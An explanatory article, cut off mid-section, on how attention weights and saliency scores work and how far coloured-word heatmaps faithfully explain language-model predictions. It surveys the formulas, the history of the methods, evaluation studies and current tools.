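# Saliency heatmaps and raw attention scores as explanations of language models

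## What are attention weights, saliency scores and heatmaps?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes an output, such as a probability for every possible next word in a chatbot or a label like "negative review" in a classifier. The computation uses millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why the model produced an output just by reading them. Researchers and tool builders therefore often present an explanation as a heatmap, a copy of the input text in which words that supposedly mattered more are coloured darker. The colours can represent either attention weights or saliency scores. An attention weight is a number that the model computes on the way to its output, and it sets how much one position in the text draws on another. A saliency score is an estimate of how much a piece of the input affected a chosen output, and it comes from a separate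 procedure run on the model.

### From words to hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The paper's English–German translation model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned list of numbers (512 in that paper), and adds a code for the token's position. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, or vector, for every position. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. A transformer layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the hidden states carry the original embedding forward along with what each layer has added.

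The embedding for "it" is the same in every sentence, but the hidden state for "it" a few layers up varies because attention has mixed in information from other words. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". A model that processes text from left to right computes the hidden state for "it" before reaching the words that show whether the pronoun means the chicken or the road. The book's drawing shades "chicken" and "road" darkly because that hidden state draws heavily on both.

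### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is the unit that does this mixing. It first multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The query represents the position whose hidden state the head is updating. The key represents a position when the head compares it with a query. The value holds the information a position passes on.

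The head then compares the query at position i with the key at position j by a dot product: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides the sum by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

A function called the softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights together make 1:

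αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation for all positions at once as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V, where Q, K and V stack the query, key and value vectors. In a left-to-right model, the sums include only the current position and earlier ones.

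Suppose there are only three tokens, their dot products with the query are 16, 8 and 0, and dₖ is 64, as in the original transformer. Dividing by 8, the square root of dₖ, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first weight would exceed 0.999 and the other two would be nearly zero. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training signals become extremely small.

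Jurafsky and Martin call the number before the softmax the "score" and the number after it the "weight", but writers on explanation use the terms more loosely. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use "attention score" for the number after the softmax. In this second usage, a "raw attention score" is an attention weight that nobody has averaged, corrected or combined with anything else. The weight alone does not determine how much a token adds to the sum, because the value vector it multiplies may be long or short. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, also receive large weights even though their content matters little.

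### A single layer of attention, or thousands of heads

Much of the early argument about attention as explanation concerned the BiLSTM classifier, an older and simpler design. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time, once from each end, and keeps a running memory. It produces one hidden state per word, and a single attention layer sits on top.

Jain and Wallace (2019) define attention formally in *Attention is not Explanation*. The attention layer compares each hidden state hₜ with a query, which may come from a question or a second sentence. Bastings and Filippova explain that when there is only one text, the query is a learned vector or is left out. The comparison can be a scaled dot product or a small neural network. A softmax then gives one weight αₜ per word, and the layer forms the sum Σₜ αₜ hₜ, from which a final layer computes the prediction.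 In an example from Jain and Wallace, such a model reads a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" and outputs 0.01, close to the negative end of its scale. The word "waste" stands out most in their heatmap of the weights.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because each word has one weight and the model computes its prediction directly from the weighted sum of hidden states. The weights therefore look like a list of which words mattered, although each word's hidden state already contains some information about the neighbouring words.

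A transformer produces many lists of attention weights instead of one, because each layer has several heads and each head computes a separate list for every token. The original transformer had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Llama-3.1-70B, a much-studied open model, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in total, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). If each word of the chicken sentence is one token, a BiLSTM classifier computes 11 attention weights for it. A left-to-right transformer computes 66 per head, because each token has a weight for itself and for every earlier token. Llama-3.1-70B therefore computes about 338,000 weights for the same eleven words. Anyone who wants to colour the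 sentence has to pick a layer, a head and a position, or average over them.

Some recent models have layers without such weights. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of another type. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Kimi Delta Attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as it processes the text, whereas ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one. Those 69 layers therefore have no softmax weights to display.

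### How saliency methods score a token

Saliency methods relate the input to the output across the whole network, so the user does not have to choose an attention head but does have to choose which output to explain. In a classifier, this is usually the score f(x) for one class. For a model that generates text, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the log-probability of a generated token as a typical target, so a reply of fifty tokens can have fifty sets of saliency scores, one for each token.

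The simplest score is the gradient norm. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the input numbers changes very slightly. Since the embedding xᵢ of token i has many entries, its gradient is a vector too, and the score is the length of that vector:

‖∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ‖

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, brought gradients of this kind from image recognition to text. They kept the gradient's absolute value for each of the 60 embedding dimensions instead of merging them into one number per word. For "I hate the movie", the values were largest at "hate" in all three of their recurrent models.

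Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

xᵢ · ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The idea comes from linear models, where an analyst multiplies each coefficient by the value of its feature to see how much the feature contributed to the output. The result can be positive or negative, so a token can count for or against the output. For a non-linear network, it is only a first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear near the given input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers later rediscovered the calculation and renamed it attribution patching.

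Both scores fail where the curve goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of a single input that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero. Gradient norm and gradient times input are then zero as well, although the input is the only thing that could have lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

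IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For text, the formula gives a score for each entry of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5%.

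The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, though they concede that no actual text corresponds to such an input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as other options and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Under the formula, a token whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever it does in the model. The straight path is also a convention. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) credits Sanyal and Ren with adapting it to the discrete set of embeddings that language models use.

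Leave-one-out needs no calculus. Remove token i, run the model again and take the difference:

f(x) − f(x without token i)

A word can be removed by deleting it or by overwriting its embedding with zeros, a variant known as occlusion. A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. Jain and Wallace compare all the output probabilities before and after the removal and take half the sum of the absolute differences, so their score measures the size of a change but not its direction. Because the method removes one token at a time, it can miss words that have similar effects on the output. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may hardly change the output, so both get low scores. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, suspected the same effect among neighbouring pixels in an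 image, where removing one had little effect on the output and removing several together had a large one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, a rule divides what arrives among that layer's inputs, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, until every token has a share. The method needs a custom backward pass with separate rules for different kinds of layer. However, Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version equals gradient times input in networks whose only non-linear element is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

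### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient norm measures something different from the other scores, and Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Suppose that a person's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, however, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000 (the paper misprints the $10,000 as $1,000). The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, even though the model is the same and the second has the larger gradient.

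Bastings and Filippova apply the distinction to text. Sensitivity is how much a change in the input would change the output, and it is measured by the gradient norm. Contribution is how the word actually present affected the prediction, which gradient times input and integrated gradients estimate. They propose using "saliency" only for contribution, but Li and colleagues had already called the gradient alone a saliency score, and most writers use the term for both kinds of measure.

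*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no method can deliver both at once if it gives only one number per input feature. Even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, D slopes and a constant, which D scores cannot fully represent. Contribution scores also differ from one method to another. Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two propagation methods account correctly for the removal of every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores. They found one such case in practice, a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word counted the same regardless of the words around it. Large language models are far from linear, so we should expect two sound saliency methods to disagree on them at least some of the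 time.

### The number and the picture

The phrase "saliency heatmap" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it in captions for a grid of coloured cells that shows gradient scores. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "saliency" for the score and "heatmap" for a way of plotting it. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "heat-maps" for any explanation that scores parts of the input, including attention, so their term refers to the scores themselves. Readers therefore have to find out both which scores someone computed and how they displayed them.

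Take the sentence "The plot is dull" and a classifier with one attention layer that labels it negative. With invented figures, the four combinations look like this:

| | Raw figures | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The 0.10, plot 0.25, is 0.15, dull 0.50 | "dull" dark, "plot" medium, "The" and "is" pale |
| Saliency scores (gradient times input, for "negative") | The 0.0, plot −0.3, is 0.1, dull 1.8 | "dull" deep red, "plot" pale blue, "The" and "is" almost white |

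The attention weights are shares of a total, so they are never negative and always add up to 1. The saliency scores estimate how much each word contributed to the "negative" class score. They need not add up to 1, and the minus sign at "plot" means that the word counted slightly against the label. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual colours for such scores as red for support and blue for opposition. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same scheme, with grey for zero, on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. Their heatmap marked "how many" as a sign of a numeric question. It also marked the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, though no sensible rule would use that name.

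If both rows of the table were shaded in a single colour and the minus sign were dropped, a reader could mistake one for the other. The shading would not show that 0.50 is a share of attention and 1.8 is an estimated effect. A bar chart with a labelled axis would at least show the scale.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether such a display is a good explanation depends on what one wants from it, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer is correct.

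Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. To show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge, they also imagine a system that draws a heatmap over random content words when the model is right and over random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that look sensible, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the heatmaps would show how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand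 the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Heatmaps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption, without endorsing it, as a condition for one number per word to be faithful. "Not good" is hard to score this way because its negative force comes from the two words together, and any division of it between them is partly a convention. Jacovi and Goldberg do not conclude that heatmaps are useless. They argue that an explanation that simplifies will always lose something, so every method will have counterexamples, and calling one "not faithful" is not very informative. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

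## Why did coloured words become the usual way to present attention?

Pictures of attention weights first appeared in machine translation, where they showed which words of a sentence correspond to which words of its translation. Researchers then drew them for image captions, customer reviews and hospital records, and began to describe them as explanations of a model's decision. Saliency pictures came from separate work on image recognition, but by the late 2010s the two kinds looked much alike.

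### From word alignments to explanations

Early translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. To fix this, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a model that keeps one vector for each English word. Before it produces a French word, the model computes a weight for every English position and takes the weighted sum of the vectors. They drew the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and each square shaded from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. Most bright squares lie along the diagonal, because the two languages mostly put their words in the same order. The bright squares run in the opposite direction at "European Economic Area", because its translation, "zone économique européenne",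 reverses the word order.

Readers had good reasons to trust these grids. Translation researchers already worked with word alignments, and anyone who knows both languages can check one. The model had a single attention layer, so a grid showed every weight it computed for the sentence pair. Three of the four published grids came from randomly selected test sentences. But Bahdanau and colleagues also wrote that the grids show which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word, which is a stronger claim than that the words match. The vector at "Area" carries information from neighbouring words too, so a bright square there doesn't mean that the information came from "Area" alone.

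*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the mechanism to a model that writes captions for photographs. For each word of the caption, the model computes 196 weights, one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid over the photograph. Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph, so that white patches mark large weights. The result looks like a soft spotlight on an object, with a smooth outline that comes from the blur. A penalty used in training also affected the pictures by pushing the model to spread its weights evenly over the photograph in the course of a caption. Xu and colleagues said the overlays added "an extra layer of interpretability" and used them to get a sense of why some captions were wrong.

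A text classifier gives one label per document, so a single row of weights is enough, and researchers can colour the words themselves instead of drawing a grid. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, did this with Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions. Their model computes a weight for each word within its sentence and another for each sentence within the document. The display uses blue for words and red for sentences. Multiplying the two weights would have made words in minor sentences almost invisible, so they took the square root of the sentence weight first:

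shade = √(sentence weight) × word weight

Suppose two words each have half the weight in their own sentence, and the sentences have weights of 0.64 and 0.04. The plain products are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 16 to 1. The displayed shades are 0.40 and 0.10, a ratio of 4 to 1. The adjustment is sensible and the paper discloses it, but the colours no longer match the numbers in the model.

Yang and colleagues argued that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Part of their evidence was a set of reviews in which words like "delicious" and "amazing" stand out. They also found that "good" tends to get larger weights in reviews with high ratings, and "bad" in reviews with low ones. But a version of the model that averaged all words and sentences was only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate on the six datasets, so most of the accuracy did not depend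 on learned attention weights.

Medical researchers had a practical need for explanations, and two well-known systems met it differently. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures in patients' records. They pointed out that the attention weight of a visit tells a doctor which visit mattered but not why, since one visit can include several diagnoses and drugs. They therefore kept part of the model simple enough to take apart. The vector for a visit is a plain sum of the vectors for its medical codes. Two recurrent networks produce only the weights, which are a number α for each visit and a vector β that scales each entry of the visit's vector. The contribution of code k at visit j is then

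ω = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ

Here eₖ is the vector for the code, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, W holds the weights of the final layer, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code appears at that visit and 0 otherwise. The formula treats α and β as fixed, although both also depend on the codes.

Choi and colleagues plotted these contributions over time for one patient who developed heart failure. Old skin complaints contributed little, while recent heart problems contributed a lot. When they added two kinds of heart medication to the record, the drugs made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 0.247 to 0.217. A display of the visit weights could not have shown a drug lowering the risk, because those weights are never negative. This makes RETAIN an odd example of "attention as explanation", though later papers often cite it as one.

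In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) used the attention weights themselves to explain predictions. Their model reads a hospital discharge summary, about 1,500 words long on average, and predicts which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. The model weights the text separately for each code. To explain a code, the system extracts the four-word stretch with the largest weight and adds five words of context on either side.

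Mullenbach and colleagues noted that earlier papers had highlighted text by attention without asking people to evaluate the result. For 100 predicted codes, they showed a physician snippets from four methods, without naming the methods, and asked which snippets adequately explained the code. The physician found 46 of the attention snippets informative, compared with 48 from a method that ignored the model and searched the text for words resembling the code's official description. The comparison gave this second method some advantage by leaving out cases where it found no match. Attention did slightly better on snippets that the physician called highly informative, with 22 against 20. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the test measured plausibility, since a snippet can be good medical evidence for a code whether or not the model used it.

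By 2019, researchers were also using attention weights as evidence about discrimination. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) studied gender bias in classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. They used the attention weights of one classifier, a recurrent network, to examine which words were most predictive, and were interested in words that still hint at gender after names and pronouns are removed. Misreading the weights matters more in such an audit than in classifying restaurant reviews, because an auditor who sees a gendered word in a pale colour may conclude that the classifier ignores it.

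Jain and Wallace listed six papers that claimed attention provides interpretability, including the captioning paper and both medical ones. They admitted that one of them had made such a claim himself. They also had the impression that translation papers rarely stressed interpretability. The claim was therefore most common in tasks such as classification, where readers have no known alignment to check the weights against, as bilingual readers of a translation do.

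### Saliency maps arrive from image recognition

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of a photograph affect a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". They took the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. A colour pixel has three values, so they kept the largest of the three absolute gradients and used it as the pixel's brightness in a saliency map. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

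They also tested the maps by using them to locate objects in a public competition, and got an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained without object locations, so the maps must have carried some information about location. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a more direct approach, the image version of leave-one-out, in which the researchers covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

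Li and colleagues, who brought gradients to text, sometimes kept a separate value for every embedding dimension. But for a network that reads a sentence and then reproduces it word by word, they averaged each word's 1,000 gradient values. This gave one number for each pair of words, and the resulting figure is a grid much like Bahdanau's, except that its shades represent gradients.

Li and colleagues also published a misleading heatmap. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", their simplest network's saliency scores were high only in the second half. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second half alone as positive, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie", which had low scores.

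Surveys soon treated attention and saliency as similar methods. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, introduces saliency and then calls attention "a model-internal way to extract similar information". Coloured text had also become a format for almost any number assigned to a word. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), for example, includes a heatmap of a single neuron's activation, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

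### The appeal of attention weights

Attention displays became common partly because attention itself did. Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, collected 6,567 papers from 2014 onwards and found that the number grew markedly each year. In most of this work, attention was a module that researchers could add to an existing network. They added it to improve accuracy, and it also gave them weights they could display.

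The weights were also convenient. In a classifier with one attention layer, each token has a single share of a fixed total, which fits a colour scale from white to dark without any adjustment. Unlike saliency scores, the weights need no extra computation, and nobody has to choose a baseline or an output to explain. But because no output is chosen, the same colours have to explain both the "positive" and "negative" scores, unless the model has separate weights for each label, as Mullenbach's does.

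The word "attention" probably helped too. Choi and colleagues described their model as mimicking how a physician goes through a patient's record, and Xu and colleagues offered to show what their model "sees". Such language makes a weighted average sound like a person reading, and highlighted text fits that impression because it looks like something a reader has marked up.

Some of the convenience has since gone. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting models that write code. They report that extracting the weights and other internal figures makes the tool slower than ordinary software for running models, and that it has limited use with closed commercial models because it needs access to the weights.

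### From 1.44 million weights to 100 colours

A transformer computes far more attention weights than a heatmap of coloured words can show. Google released BERT-base in 2018, and it became a standard model for classifying text. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. BERT reads in both directions, so each token has a weight for every token in the text. With 100 tokens, a head computes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights and the whole model computes 1.44 million. A heatmap of the same text has only 100 colours, one for every 14,400 weights, so whoever draws it has to decide what to leave out.

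The first decision is which layer, head and row to show. A row holds the weights that one position gives to all the others. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every text, and a classifier usually computes its label from the marker's final hidden state, so the marker's row in the last layer is a common choice. For a chatbot, the obvious choice is the row for the position from which the model predicted the word being explained.

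Anyone who doesn't want to pick a single head has to combine several, and the method can change which word looks darkest. Suppose one of 12 heads gives "refund" a weight of 0.60, the other eleven give it 0.01, and all twelve give "please" 0.10. The average is about 0.06 for "refund" and 0.10 for "please", so "please" is darker. Taking the maximum gives "refund" 0.60, which makes it much darker than "please". Neither method is wrong. Combining layers raises the same problem, and methods such as attention rollout multiply the weights of successive layers.

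The remaining steps look minor. The designer merges word fragments into whole words, giving each word the sum, average or largest of its fragments' weights. They usually remove special markers, and sometimes punctuation. They then rescale the remaining weights, often by dividing them all by the largest, and apply a colour scale.

These steps can change a picture completely. The table gives invented weights for the review "The service was painfully slow". The model splits "painfully" into two tokens, and the start marker, an attention sink, receives 0.80 of the weight. The percentages give the strength of the colour.

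| Token | Weight | Scale from 0 to 1 | Markers dropped, larger fragment kept, divided by maximum | Markers dropped, fragments added, divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.80 | 80% | not shown | not shown |
| The | 0.01 | 1% | 25% | 20% |
| service | 0.02 | 2% | 50% | 40% |
| was | 0.01 | 1% | 25% | 20% |
| painful + ly | 0.03 + 0.02 | 3% and 2% | 75% | 100% |
| slow | 0.04 | 4% | 100% | 80% |
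| end marker | 0.07 | 7% | not shown | not shown |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the whole review is almost white. If the designer drops the markers and divides by the largest remaining weight, "slow" gets full colour even though it holds only 4% of the total weight. If the designer also adds the fragments of "painfully" together, that word becomes the darkest. The finished heatmap doesn't show that the words share just 13% of the weight. It would look the same if every word had five times its present weight and the markers shared the remaining 35%.

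Dropping the markers is still reasonable, since a dark start marker followed by uncoloured words would not help anyone compare the words. But the caption should give the layer, the head and the share of the weight left out of the picture, because the colours can't show any of these.

Saliency heatmaps involve some of the same decisions. Fragments still need merging, and dividing by the maximum still gives the top word full colour, however small its score.

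### What the tools display

Jesse Vig's BertViz (2019) leaves many of these choices to the user. It draws lines between tokens, heavier for larger attention weights, and the user can select a layer and head or view thumbnails of all of them. The Language Interpretability Tool, which Google researchers released in 2020, displays attention by layer and head in one panel and colours the tokens by saliency score in another. Inseq (2023), a programming library for models that generate text, mainly produces saliency scores, in a table with a row for each input token and a column for each generated one. It can also extract attention weights.

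Several systems from 2026 use the word "attention" for something other than attention weights. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for non-specialists. Its heatmaps show saliency scores, which Inseq computes from gradients, from integrated gradients or by removing tokens. In the paper's example, "France" gets the highest score in the prompt "The capital of France is". Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the model "attends to the subject", but saliency scores do not measure attention weights.

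ELIA also has a second AI model describe each heatmap in words. An automatic check confirmed 181 of the 204 statements tested from these descriptions. The check compares each statement with the saliency scores, so it can detect errors in the description but not whether the heatmap misrepresents the model. *Explaining Explanations* (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attention maps" for pictures of how a French model distinguishes news from opinion, but the numbers in those maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, so they are saliency scores too.

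TokenScope colours each generated token by the probability the model gave it, from red for the lowest through orange and dark yellow to black for the highest. It shows attention in separate views, for each head and as an average over heads, and the user can choose the layer. The tool can also combine the attention weights of all the tokens in an expression, a statement or a line of code, which suits programmers better than fragments of words.

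TokenScope's "attention mass" score is supposed to be the average weight that a token receives from all later tokens. But the published formula always divides the sum of those weights by N − 1, where N is the number of tokens in the text, so it favours early tokens, which have more tokens after them. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, tokens 1 and 90 each receive a weight of 0.05 from every later token. Token 1 has 99 later tokens and scores 0.05, while token 90 has only ten and scores about 0.005.

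VISTA differs most from its own description. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a lightweight form of attention visualisation that works with any language model and avoids the extra memory that computing gradients requires. Its basic score uses neither attention weights nor gradients. The program looks up each word of the prompt in GloVe, a public collection of word vectors, and adds the vectors together. It then removes one word at a time and measures how much the sum changes in direction and in length. It also compares the word's vector with the sum, entry by entry, and multiplies the three results.

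For "The AI system processes natural language effectively", Ahmed and colleagues report a score of 10.60 for "AI" and 0.0018 for "The". These numbers describe the word vectors. The basic calculation never runs the language model, so the heatmap for a prompt would be the same for every model. Word order doesn't affect a sum, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would also get identical scores.

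## What do raw attention weights show, and what do they hide?

An attention weight is the number by which a head multiplies a value vector, so it shows where the head moves information from. In some heads, the largest weights follow grammar so closely that researchers can use them to identify parts of a sentence's structure. But a word's effect on the output also depends on the value vector, on what earlier layers have put into it, and on parts of the network that have no attention weights. The weight alone therefore doesn't measure that effect, although people often treat it as if it did.

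### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a very simple parser. For every word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. They checked these predictions against newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical relations, and compared the heads' accuracy with that of a crude baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one.

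| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance guess |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor to the thing possessed | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best of 144 heads will often beat a crude guess slightly by luck, so the 0.2-point lead for noun modifiers means nothing. The 47-point lead for direct objects is too large to put down to luck, and it is especially notable because nobody trained BERT on grammatical labels. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. Its largest weight went to a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for matching identical words and 69% for a small rule-based system.

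No single head parses whole sentences well. Clark and colleagues did much better with a small classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with public word vectors. It found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that track single grammatical relations but none that parses whole sentences well. They concluded that analysing the weights directly may reveal little of what such models have learned about syntax.

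A head can match a grammatical relation without the model depending on it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by removing heads from translation models. They first identified heads that nearly always point to a neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and one that points to the rarest words in the sentence. They then continued training an English–Russian model with a penalty for each head it kept. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads, which process the source sentence, lowered the model's BLEU (a translation score out of 100) by 0.15. The positional and grammatical heads were removed last. Because training continued during the pruning, the remaining heads may have taken over some work from the removed ones, but the order of removal is still good evidence that the model used the positional and grammatical heads.

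A tool that displays the head with the most concentrated attention would miss the rare-word head, whose largest weights were small on average. Yet a form of relevance propagation ranked it as by far the most important head in the first layer.

Later work has tested such heads by intervening on them. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared pairs of sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, and "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from the model's run on one sentence into its run on the other, and measured how much the next-word prediction changed. In Pythia 1B, an open research model, a few heads in the middle layers carried the information in all seven constructions of this type. But for words like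 "any", which need a trigger such as "no" or "if" earlier in the sentence, the important heads varied from one construction to the next, so a head that matters for one grammatical pattern may not matter for a similar one.

### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

The best-known specialised heads in modern language models are induction heads. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head helps the model continue with "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that came right after the previous occurrence of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. An attention heatmap can show prefix matching but not copying.

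*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them. It did worse at finding those examples when it replaced its usual measure with one that checks only where the head attends. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another case where attention weights could mislead, in an older open model called GPT-J. On prompts that give a few worked examples of a task, several influential heads put their largest weights on the example answers, much as induction heads would. But on random repeated tokens, some of those heads did not show the induction pattern at all.

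Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might explain most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work with. Their evidence was causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with a few examples about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads hurt it badly. But Olsson and colleagues had measured how much easier the 500th token is to predict than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth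 Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that both kinds of head contribute, with induction heads more important in models that reuse their layers or gained layers during training. An induction head's attention pattern is therefore easy to recognise, but how much a model's answer depends on that head varies with the task and the architecture.

### The length of the value vector

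The first thing missing from a heatmap of weights is the vector that each weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

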